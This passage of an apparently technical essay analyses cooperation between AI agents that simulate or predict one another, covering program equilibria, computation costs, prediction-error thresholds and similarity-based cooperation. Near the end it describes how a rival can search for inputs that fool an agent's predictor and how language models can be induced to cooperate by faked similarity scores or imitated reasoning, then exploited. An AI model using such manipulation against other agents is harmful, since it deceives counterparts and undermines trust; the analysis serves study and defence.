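In the trust game only A checks, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma both agents may want to, which gives each a reason to leave the checking to the other. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits one of four programs, which can read each other's code. A player loses m for each level of modelling their program uses.

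| Program | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | 0 |
| DefectBot | Always defect | 0 |
| FairBot | Cooperate if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it | m |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot | 2m |

PrudentBot needs the second level because its opponent may also search for proofs. For example, to prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's own search would fail.

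FairBot cooperates with every program here except DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with defectors. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
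| **FairBot** | 2 − m | 1 − m | 2 − m | 2 − m |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 − 2m | 1 − 2m | 2 − 2m | 2 − 2m |

If m were zero, two FairBots would be in equilibrium, with 2 points each. With any positive penalty m, a player facing FairBot does better by switching to CooperateBot, which avoids the penalty and which FairBot still cooperates with. The other player can then switch to DefectBot and get 3. The best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. If each player has to settle on one of the four programs, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, however small m is.

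Cooperation can survive if the players choose their programs at random. Suppose each submits PrudentBot with probability p, CooperateBot with probability k and FairBot the rest of the time. The average payoffs against this mixture are:

- CooperateBot: 2(1 − p), because only PrudentBot exploits it.
- FairBot: 2 − m, because every program in the mixture cooperates with it.
- PrudentBot: 2 + k − 2m, because it gains an extra point against CooperateBot.

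All three programs must have the same average payoff, or a player would drop the worst. CooperateBot and FairBot do equally well when p, the probability of PrudentBot, is m/2. FairBot and PrudentBot do equally well when k, the probability of CooperateBot, is m. The players therefore submit PrudentBot with probability m/2, CooperateBot with probability m and FairBot with probability 1 − 3m/2, and each program averages 2 − m. When m = 0.1, the shares are 5 percent PrudentBot, 10 percent CooperateBot and 85 percent FairBot, and the average payoff is 1.9.

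CooperateBot loses no points for checking its opponent, but PrudentBot exploits it just often enough to cancel that advantage. The points PrudentBot gains from CooperateBot offset those it loses for its extra level of modelling. No program that decides by proving things about its opponent can average more than 2 − m against this mixture. To do so, it would have to respond to all three programs as PrudentBot does while using only one level of modelling, and no such program exists.

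DefectBot sets the limit on m because it gets 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against the others, for an average of 1 + 2m. When m is above 1/3, this exceeds 2 − m and the mixture is no longer an equilibrium. With the payoffs used in most of the earlier examples (3, 1, 4 and 0), the same calculation gives a limit of 1/2, a quarter of the 2 points each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting.

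Exploratory simulations give some idea of whether a population would reach such a mixture. In one model, each of the four programs spread in proportion to its average payoff. After a small disturbance, the programs' shares slowly spiralled away from the cooperative mixture. But when m was small, almost every starting population entered a long cycle in which nearly all the programs were FairBots most of the time. CooperateBots gradually spread because they avoided the penalty, PrudentBots then spread by exploiting them, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed rare unless they made up almost the entire population at the start, in which case the other programs met each other too rarely to offset their modelling penalties.

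In a second model, each newcomer permanently adopted the program that would do best against the existing population. Newcomers chose DefectBot only if the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots. These results come from four programs and two simple growth rules, so they are only suggestive. The penalty is also the same for every opponent, although proving that a one-line program cooperates takes far less work than proving it for a program that searches for proofs itself. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of simulation, in which every instruction uses energy. The evolving programs largely stopped stealing energy from each other, although they did not predict one another.

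### Payoffs that shrink with every step

FairBot is vulnerable to programs that save computation by cooperating without checking. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, describes programs that would punish this shortcut. His model multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program runs and δ is slightly less than 1. A program that never stops gets 0. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², at which a trillion steps reduce a payoff to about 37 percent of its original value.

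Each player submits a program that works as follows:

1. Compare the opponent's code with the code it is supposed to have, apart from a random string that each player chooses.
2. If the code matches, combine the two random strings and play the action that the result selects.
3. If it doesn't match, simulate the opponent, find out which action it takes, and reply with the action that leaves it with the least.

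In equilibrium the code always matches, so the programs only read and compare code, and neither simulates the other. A program that cooperated without reading its opponent's code would save those steps, but its own code would no longer match, so the opponent would punish it. The random strings let the players coordinate, for instance by choosing each of two outcomes half the time. Neither player can bias the result if the other's string is truly random.

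Fortnow used these programs to prove a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs players can get in equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff here is what it gets from its best reply when the other player commits to the single action that leaves it worst off. If a random choice among a game's outcomes gives each player at least its minimax payoff on average, then for some δ below 1 the players can get as close to those average payoffs as they like in equilibrium. The theorem covers games with non-negative payoffs in which each player can do better than its minimax payoff.

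The last condition matters because a player who loses no payoff by deviating may do so to save even a tiny amount of time. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player would get 1 by following the agreed program, but could also get 1 by immediately choosing a particular action, whatever the other player did. It therefore skips the program, and the agreement fails.

The discount factor δ has to be close to 1 because checking code takes time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who follows the agreed program for t steps gets 3δᵗ, while one who defects at once gets about 1, so following the program is worthwhile only if t is less than about 1.1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, that allows 10 steps, which is barely enough to read a line of code. Fortnow's suggested value allows about 1.1 trillion steps.

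Even that is too few for a full simulation of a language model. The replay of 20,000 tokens described earlier took about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. If each operation counts as a step, the payoff would have to shrink by less than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per step for A to prefer a replay followed by mutual cooperation to defecting at once. Fortnow's programs avoid this computation, but only with an opponent whose code they were written to match. They would treat an opponent that was willing to cooperate but had different code as a defector.

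In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting hurts the other player most whichever action they choose, so even punishment needs no simulation. Punishment does need simulation in Fortnow's largest-integer game, where the player who names the larger integer wins $100 and a tie splits the money. The game has no ordinary equilibrium because a player can always gain by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's model, both programs can name 1 and get almost $50 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program simulates it and names its number plus one.

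Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, gave each player its own discount rate. If two players' payoffs shrink equally fast per second, the player with the faster computer loses less per step, so it can run more steps for the same loss. Fortnow and Santhanam prefer gradual discounting to a strict deadline because finishing in 101 seconds instead of 100 should usually make little difference. They also discount each player's payoff only for its own steps, since a player who finishes early can use the spare time for something else. But if two AIs are negotiating against a fixed deadline, a prediction that arrives a second late may be worthless, so they would face both discounting and a strict deadline.

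### Other effects of costly computation

Charging an agent for computation can change its best action even when it has no rival. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a player who has to determine whether a large number is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation were free, the player should always work out the answer. Otherwise, working it out is worthwhile only if the computation costs less than the extra $1, so the player should decline when the number is large enough. In the trust game, A can similarly walk out instead of using computation to learn what B will do.

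In Halpern and Pass's general model, a player's payoff can depend on the running time, memory or size of its program. Some games then have no equilibrium. Suppose rock-paper-scissors players lose 1 point for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 points for using one that randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the penalty, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player randomises. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching. Halpern and Pass show that having no penalty for randomising is one of the conditions that help to guarantee an equilibrium. The cooperative equilibrium in the trust game also relies on randomising, so a penalty could upset it in the same way. An AI can generate a random number with very little computation, so the penalty would usually be small.

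Penalties for computation can also support cooperation. Neyman showed that a limit on memory makes cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Halpern and Pass instead reduce a player's payoff for using memory. Tit for tat needs no memory in their model because each player receives the opponent's last move as input, but a program that waits until the last round to defect has to count the rounds, which takes memory.

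With these payoffs, defecting in the last round, N, gains 2 points. If payoffs in that round are discounted by a factor of δᴺ, the gain is worth 2δᴺ points. For 50 rounds and δ = 0.9, that is about 0.01 points, so a memory penalty of 0.01 points is roughly enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass assume that players already know how much compute every program uses and which program is best for them. An AI that has to decide whether a simulation is worth the compute also uses compute to make that decision.

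### Which stakes justify a full simulation

When A and B are equally capable, a full simulation of B takes about as much compute as B's deliberation. For current language models, that compute often costs little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the replay that cost $1 in the earlier example costs $0.80 with this newer model, plus the price of the input. OpenAI charges $10 per million for GPT-6 Sol, so the same output would cost $0.20.

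Longer deliberation costs more. On its general set of tests, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $3.76 per task for Fable 5.1 at the highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports $17.79 per task for Opus 5 on a test of long office tasks. The table applies the trust game to these costs, keeping A's possible loss at four times its possible gain.

| What A replays | Simulation cost | Smallest gain that allows cooperation | Gain at which A keeps 90% |
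|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $0.25 | $2.50 |
| 20,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $10 |
| Average test task, Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.76 | $4.70 | $47 |
| Long office task, Claude Opus 5 | $17.79 | $22.24 | $222 |

At the original stakes, where A can gain $25,000 or lose $100,000, the $0.80 price of a replay is negligible. In equilibrium, B would defect only about eight times in a million, and A's average payoff would be $1 below $25,000. The price would matter in a market where AI agents make millions of small deals. If A gains ten cents from each deal, an $0.80 replay costs more than A could gain, and A would need a cheaper model whose cost it could spread over many encounters.

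These thresholds rise if both agents check each other. In the mixture of FairBot, CooperateBot and PrudentBot, with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, each agent's gain from mutual cooperation must be at least four times the cost of one level of modelling. If one level costs as much as the Fable 5.2 replay, the gain must be at least $3.20.

A also has to pay for its own deliberation. If this costs as much as simulating B, the trust game is worth entering only if A would gain more than 2.25 times the cost of one simulation from a successful deal, or $1.80 for the Fable 5.2 replay. B can raise A's costs by thinking longer, but B then pays more too. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. If A needs its answer sooner, it can use Anthropic's fast mode, which runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for twice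 the price, so the replay would cost $1.60.

All of this assumes that A can buy more compute. With a fixed budget of one unit, A has to give up its own deliberation to simulate B. Suppose that in the original trust game, this lowers A's payoff by 10 because A overlooks problems that it would otherwise have fixed. With 10 as the payoff lost by simulating, B defects 10 percent of the time, and A averages 12.5. If the loss would be more than 20, a full simulation isn't worth running, even if the electricity for it costs only a few cents.

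## How prediction error undermines conditional cooperation

The last section assumed that A always predicts B correctly. In practice, A may predict wrongly because it stops B's simulated reasoning too early, uses a model that leaves out something important, or runs B on slightly different input. B then knows that A might defect even if B cooperates, and might cooperate even if B defects. Both possibilities weaken B's reason to cooperate, and above a certain error rate B does better by defecting.

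### How accurate the predictions have to be

Suppose A is a conditional cooperator that predicts B's action correctly with probability p, whichever action B takes. B knows A's rule and its accuracy, but can't tell in advance when A will be wrong. With the standard payoffs, B's averages are:

- 3p if it cooperates, because A cooperates too with probability p and otherwise leaves B with 0.
- p + 4(1 − p) if it defects, because A defects too with probability p and otherwise lets B exploit it.

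Cooperating is at least as good for B as defecting when 3p ≥ 4 − 3p, so the prediction accuracy p must be at least 2/3. At 90 percent accuracy, B averages 2.7 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting. At 60 percent, B averages 1.8 by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting.

For other payoffs, let R be what each player gets when both cooperate and P what each gets when both defect. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation) and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The condition becomes

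p ≥ (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)).

The threshold is always above 1/2, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. It rises with T, the temptation to defect. The table keeps R, P and S at 3, 1 and 0.

| Temptation (T) | Accuracy A needs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 100 | 98% |

The two charitable funds from the first section would need 75 percent accuracy. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, an older paper on repeated games, contains an equivalent formula for an opponent that copies your last move with probability p. That formula also gives 2/3 for the standard payoffs.

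A shorter derivation gives the same number and is useful for the harder cases below. With the standard payoffs, B gains one point by defecting, whatever A does, and A's cooperation is worth three points to B. B should therefore cooperate only if doing so raises the chance that A cooperates by at least 1/3. We call this increase A's responsiveness. If A predicts B's choice with accuracy p, B's cooperation raises the chance that A cooperates from 1 − p to p, so A's responsiveness is 2p − 1. This reaches 1/3 when p = 2/3.

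### False trust and false suspicion

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake. False trust, with probability f, means predicting cooperation from a rival that will defect. False suspicion, with probability s, means predicting defection from a rival that will cooperate. A then cooperates with probability 1 − s if B cooperates and f if B defects, so its responsiveness is the difference, 1 − s − f. With the standard payoffs, B has a reason to cooperate as long as f + s is at most 2/3.

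B's decision here depends only on the sum of the two error rates, but the two errors harm different agents. False trust lowers A's payoff from 1 to 0. False suspicion lowers B's payoff from 3 to 0 and raises A's from 3 to 4, which gives A's designer a reason to make the predictor too suspicious. If A never trusted a defector but treated 60 percent of cooperators as defectors, B would average 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. B would still cooperate, and A would average 3.6. But if both designers made their predictors this suspicious, both agents would lose most of the gains from cooperation.

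A conditional cooperator defects by default, so missing a deadline has the same effect as predicting defection. Suppose A fails to finish its prediction with probability L, and when it does finish, it is wrong with probability e, whether B cooperates or defects. Its responsiveness is then (1 − L)(1 − 2e). With a 5 percent error rate, A can miss up to 63 percent of its deadlines before B does better by defecting. This assumes that B can't influence which deadlines A misses.

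In other games, one kind of mistake can matter much more than the other. In the trust game from the last section, B gets 25 if A trusts it and it cooperates, 150 if A trusts it and it defects, and 0 if A walks out. If A always acts on its prediction, B averages 25(1 − s) by cooperating and 150f by defecting, where s is the rate of false suspicion and f is the rate of false trust. One percentage point of false trust therefore reduces B's incentive to cooperate as much as six points of false suspicion. If both error rates are 16 percent, B averages 21 by cooperating and 24 by defecting, so it defects. Now suppose A trusts B only when it is very confident, which cuts false trust to 5 percent but raises false suspicion to 40 percent. B then averages 15 by cooperating and 7.5 by defecting, so it cooperates, even though A makes more mistakes in total.

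### How errors build up in nested simulation

So far, B's action has not depended on a prediction of A. When the agents simulate each other, a mistake at any level can pass up the chain. Take the program that cooperates outright with grounding probability g and otherwise simulates its rival and copies the result. Suppose that at every level it misreads the simulated action with probability e, whether that action is cooperation or defection, and that errors at different levels are independent.

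Let x be the probability that one of two such programs cooperates with the other. It cooperates outright with probability g. Otherwise it cooperates if the simulated rival cooperates and it reads this correctly, or if the simulated rival defects and it misreads this:

x = g + (1 − g)[(1 − e)x + e(1 − x)].

Solving for x gives

x = (g + (1 − g)e)/(1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2e)).

Without errors, x = 1 for any positive g. With errors, a lower g reduces x because it lengthens the chain. After n observations with a 5 percent error rate, the action at the top of the chain matches the one at the bottom with probability (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2, which is 95 percent for one observation and 67 percent for ten. As g approaches zero, x approaches 1/2, the same as if the two programs chose at random.

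A high g has a different disadvantage. The program cooperates with a defector with probability g + (1 − g)e and with a cooperator with probability g + (1 − g)(1 − e). Its responsiveness is the difference between the two, so the condition for B to prefer cooperating is

(1 − g)(1 − 2e) ≥ 1/3.

With no errors, g can be as high as 67 percent. The limit falls to 63 percent when e is 5 percent, 44 percent when e is 20 percent, and zero when e is 1/3. The table shows both effects when e is 5 percent.

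| g | Each copy cooperates | Average payoff of each copy | Payoff to a rival that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.91 | 2.58 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 55% | 2.09 | 1.18 |

The best g for A therefore depends on which rivals it expects to meet. Against a rival that always defects, A averages 0.48 with g = 0.5 and 0.86 with g = 0.1. If every rival is either a copy or a defector, A does better with g = 0.5 than with g = 0.1 unless more than about half are defectors. A higher g also takes less compute.

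To keep g low, A needs much more accurate observations. When e is small compared with g, the chance that a copy defects is roughly e/g. At g = 0.1, reducing e from 5 percent to 1 percent raises cooperation between copies from 76 to 92 percent.

The kind of mistake also matters. If programs only misread defection as cooperation, two copies still always cooperate, because there is never a defection to misread. If they only misread cooperation as defection, and do so 5 percent of the time, cooperation falls to 69 percent at g = 0.1 and to 17 percent at g = 0.01. No opposite error can cancel a defection once it enters the chain, so every level above copies it.

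Even when the condition on g and e holds, two copies of this program are not quite in equilibrium, because a copy sometimes defects by mistake and each mistake lowers its payoff on net. At g = 0.1 and e = 0.05, a player facing the program averages 2.53 by submitting a copy but 2.87 by submitting a program that always cooperates. The other player could then exploit the program that always cooperates by always defecting. FairBot had the same weakness when modelling an opponent reduced a player's payoff.

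The independence assumption is also too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what causes the errors. If every level runs the same flawed predictor on nearly the same input, the levels may all make the same mistake or all avoid it.

### When the predictor can ignore its own prediction

Conditional cooperation can survive a high error rate because A always acts on its prediction. If A is free to choose whatever seems best after seeing the prediction, even a tiny error rate undermines it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied a game in which a follower imperfectly observes a leader's action before responding. He found that the slightest noise in the observation eliminates the leader's first-mover advantage.

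*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through an example with these payoffs, listing the leader's first. The leader would like to commit to action X.

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays X** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays Y** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader plays X, the follower matches, and the leader gets 5. Suppose instead that the follower sees the wrong action 1 percent of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader plays X, it will treat any sign of Y as an error and still play X. The leader can then switch to Y and get 6, so playing X for certain is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play Y and the leader gets 4.

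Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In Turocy's example with 99 percent accuracy, the leader plays X 99 percent of the time. When the follower sees Y, it plays Y about 51 percent of the time, just enough to deter the leader from playing Y more often. The leader's average payoff is 4.99. Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the observation is at least 75 percent accurate.

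The trust game has the same structure, with B as the leader and A as the follower. If A were certain that B cooperates, it would ignore any prediction of defection, and B could defect safely. In the mixed equilibrium, B defects just often enough to keep A's predictions worth using. The table assumes that predicting B's action uses none of A's resources and is equally accurate for both of B's actions.

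| Accuracy | B defects | A trusts B despite predicting defection | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% | 16% | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| 95% | 1.3% | 12% | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| 90% | 2.7% | 6% | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Below 85.7% | Always | – | 0 | 0 |

In the cooperative rows, four out of five predictions of defection are false alarms, because A is indifferent between trusting and walking out only when the chance of defection is 20 percent. This gives A good reason to doubt its predictor, but if A always trusted B anyway, B would start to defect. A program that binds A to walk out after every prediction of defection would solve this problem. At 95 percent accuracy, B would then always cooperate and A would average 23.75.

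Later results differ on how far the mixed equilibrium can be relied on. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that in almost all games, small noise approximately preserves at least one outcome of the noiseless game. Van Damme and Hurkens also described a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the mixed equilibrium. But Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's game and found that only one always led to the commitment outcome. In typical cases, players ended up in the equilibrium without commitment, even as the noise approached zero. Agents that learn by trial and error may therefore fail to reach the outcomes in the cooperative rows of the table.

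A small cost of observing the leader can do the same damage as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such as competition between firms over prices or quantities, this cost leaves the players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could observe nothing. The trust game is an exception, since its mixed equilibrium survives a moderate simulation cost. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players sometimes choose a worse action by mistake. The follower then has a reason to keep checking, because the leader might do something unexpected.

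### Recognising a similar rival

A could check whether B uses the same strategy as A, instead of predicting B's action. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, studied what happens when this recognition is unreliable. Pairs of players from a population meet, and each player receives a signal about the other's strategy before acting. Players occasionally change strategy. They usually adopt the best-performing strategy already in use, sometimes copy another player regardless of that player's success, and very rarely try something new.

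If players recognise their own strategy perfectly, the population ends up cooperating fully. When recognition is imperfect but every strategy has equally good information, the population settles on a strategy that treats each signal as if half the population played a different strategy. This is because new strategies spread by imitation, so a lasting strategy must do better than any rival when each makes up half the population.

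Under their formula with the standard payoffs, a player who starts from even odds cooperates if the signal makes it more than 2/3 likely that the opponent uses the same strategy. If the signal is right with probability p whether or not the strategies match, p must exceed 2/3, the same threshold as before. Below that threshold, everyone defects. At 90 percent accuracy, players cooperate 90 percent of the time and receive an average payoff of 2.8. They all use the same strategy at that accuracy, so every defection results from a signal that wrongly shows the opponent as different.

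The result can be even worse than mutual defection if players can attack, which harms the opponent but also lowers the attacker's own payoff. In one of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples, players with intermediate levels of accuracy never cooperate, but they still attack opponents who look different. In general, more accurate information makes long-run outcomes more efficient, according to the 2007 journal version.

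#### Cooperation from a single number

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked whether two AI agents could cooperate if each saw only a single noisy number measuring how different their policies are. In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if its number is at or below that threshold. Each player's number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

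With the standard payoffs, both players can choose a threshold of 1 and always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect sometimes. The distance between the thresholds is now 0.1, which affects both players:

- Player 1 cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, or 80 percent of the time.
- Player 2 cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.9, or 90 percent of the time.

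Player 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from player 2's, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. A change that makes one player's policy less cooperative also makes it less similar to the other player's, and the other player responds to the lower similarity.

Full cooperation is possible here because the noise has an upper limit. Two identical policies never see a number above 1, so with a threshold of 1 they always cooperate with each other. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so any finite threshold will sometimes cause a copy to defect against another. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if A's cooperation is worth 2 points to B instead of 3, the equilibrium threshold can't be higher than the most likely value of the noise. With normal noise, identical policies then cooperate at most half the time. With the standard payoffs, the same calculation gives a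 limit of about 95 percent.

They also proved that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. For symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, they found conditions under which the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. One condition is that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. This removes the lopsided outcomes that full access to source code allows.

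Learning to use such a number is difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. When each network simply learned the best reply to the other, all 26 runs ended in roughly mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents. Twenty-six of these runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after practice but cooperated less after training against each other.

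#### How language models respond to similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score from 0 to 100 percent before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent, at a score of 80 percent, but it never cooperated at 100 percent. Each rate comes from only ten samples.

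Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, which makes cooperation worthwhile at any score above 1/3 with the standard payoffs. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to 2/3.

The argument for cooperating based on similarity is more controversial than the argument for conditional cooperation. If A is a conditional cooperator, its prediction depends on what B will do, so B's designer can change A's action by changing B's. A similarity score may show only that two agents tend to act alike. Followers of causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by its effects, would still defect. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice reveals about the other player, so it can recommend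 cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini typically reasoned causally, treating the other agent's choice as separate from its own.

### Mistakes in repeated play

If A and B meet many times, each can respond to the other's last move, but the effects of a mistake can also last longer. Suppose both play tit for tat, and A once defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that, A defects and B cooperates. They keep alternating, so each gets 4 in one round and 0 in the next, averaging 2 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

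Another mistake can end the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. If every move has the same small, independent chance of being wrong, the four outcomes become equally common in the long run, and each player averages 2 however small that chance is. Short games suffer much less, because with a 1 percent error rate the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit for tat's performance, and that adding some unconditional generosity fixes this without risking exploitation.

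A generous player forgives each defection with some probability. The table gives long-run averages for two equally generous players who each make the wrong move 1 percent of the time.

| Chance of forgiving | Each player cooperates | Average payoff | Payoff to a rival that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 92% | 2.83 | 1.32 |
| 33% | 97% | 2.94 | 2.01 |
| 67% | 99% | 2.97 | 2.99 |

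Occasionally forgiving defections restores most of the cooperation lost to prediction errors. But it also benefits deliberate defectors, and when a player forgives about 67 percent of defections, a rival does as well by always defecting as by cooperating. This limit again comes from responsiveness, since such a player is only about 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

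*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with two other remedies, contrition and Pavlov. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without defecting in response. If A slips, it gets 4 in that round and 0 in the next, when B retaliates, and then both cooperate again. A Pavlov player changes its action whenever its last payoff was low. After A's slip, B switches to defection because it got 0, while A keeps defecting because it got 4. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The slip lowers the players' combined score by 4 points under contrition and 6 under Pavlov.

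Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit for tat is a very effective remedy for noise when the other players have not adapted to it. When they have, contrite tit for tat is even better because it restores cooperation quickly.

Contrition requires a player to know that it made the mistake. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection, B believes its retaliation is justified, while A sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too. A prediction error also starts as a misreading, but the player that made it can discover it if the players see each other's moves afterwards. If A defected because it expected B to defect, and then sees that B cooperated, A knows that it was at fault and can accept B's retaliation in the next round.

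A can't use contrition in a single encounter because there is no next round. It could still use generosity in nested simulation, by forgiving a simulated defection with probability z. But this has exactly the same effect on cooperation as raising the grounding probability from g to g + (1 − g)z, whatever the error rate. Raising g is better because it also avoids some simulations.

### Errors that a rival can find

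All the thresholds above assume that B can't tell when A will be wrong. Suppose A makes mistakes at random 5 percent of the time. B then averages 2.85 by cooperating and 1.15 by defecting, so it cooperates. But suppose instead that all the mistakes occur when B's code contains a particular unusual phrase, and B's designer discovers the phrase. B can include it, defect every time and get 4. A's false-trust rate against this rival is then 100 percent, even though its accuracy on ordinary rivals is still 95 percent.

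B's designer can look for such a weakness by writing many versions of a program that defects and running a copy of A's predictor on each. If each version independently has a 5 percent chance of fooling the predictor, 14 versions give about an even chance of finding one that works, and 59 give a 95 percent chance. If the false-trust rate is reduced to 1 percent, a 95 percent chance still takes only 299 versions. The designer risks little by trying, because it can submit a cooperative program if the search fails. When the predictor's errors are fixed rather than random, a low error rate protects A only if the search takes more resources than the possible gain is worth to B.

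Searching for a version of B that fools A's predictor fails if the predictor's errors come from fresh random samples each time, because a version that fooled it once has no better chance of fooling it again. A may therefore be safer with a predictor that makes random errors than with one that makes fewer but repeatable errors. A could also choose its test inputs at random after B's code is fixed. B would still know A's rule and overall accuracy, which is enough to see that cooperating is in its interest, but it could not prepare for the particular test.

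Similarity signals can be manipulated in the same way. Kundu and colleagues told their models that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't help predict how another agent will act. Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the meaningless scores much as they did to the others. A rival that could fake a high score could therefore get them to cooperate and then defect against them.

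Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that they almost always defected when similarity scores were based on measured agreement. When the models rated each other after reading the other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores and cooperated much more. A rival could exploit this by writing reasoning that resembles A's without intending to act on it.

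Levine and Pesendorfer study the effect of such a disguise on a whole population by adding a strategy that no other player can distinguish from its own. Players using it learn nothing about their opponents and always choose the action that reduces their own payoff least, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. Players who cooperate only with their own kind cooperate with them as often as with one another, but they never cooperate in return. In the long run, cooperation disappears from the population, however well the other strategies can tell one another apart.

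## When the rival makes its decision cheap to predict

So far, A has had to predict whatever computation B uses. But if B wants A's trust, it has a reason to make its decision easy to check, even if this takes extra work.

### Handing the decision to a short program

B's neural network can evaluate the joint plan and then submit a short program that makes the final choice, so A has to predict only that program. The program must not consult the network before choosing, or A would have to predict the network as well.

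The simplest suitable program is the equality check, which Tennenholtz used in his proof about the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares its own text with that of the other player's program, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, both cooperate and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B can't gain by changing its program.

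The check compares the other program's text without running it, so it can't start a chain of nested simulations. Comparing two programs of 1,000 characters takes about 1,000 steps, while replaying the language model in the earlier example took 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Tennenholtz showed that the same comparison works in other games if the program contains an instruction for each player and a punishment for anyone whose text differs. The program can then sustain any average payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Fortnow's programs for players whose payoffs shrink with every step use a similar comparison.

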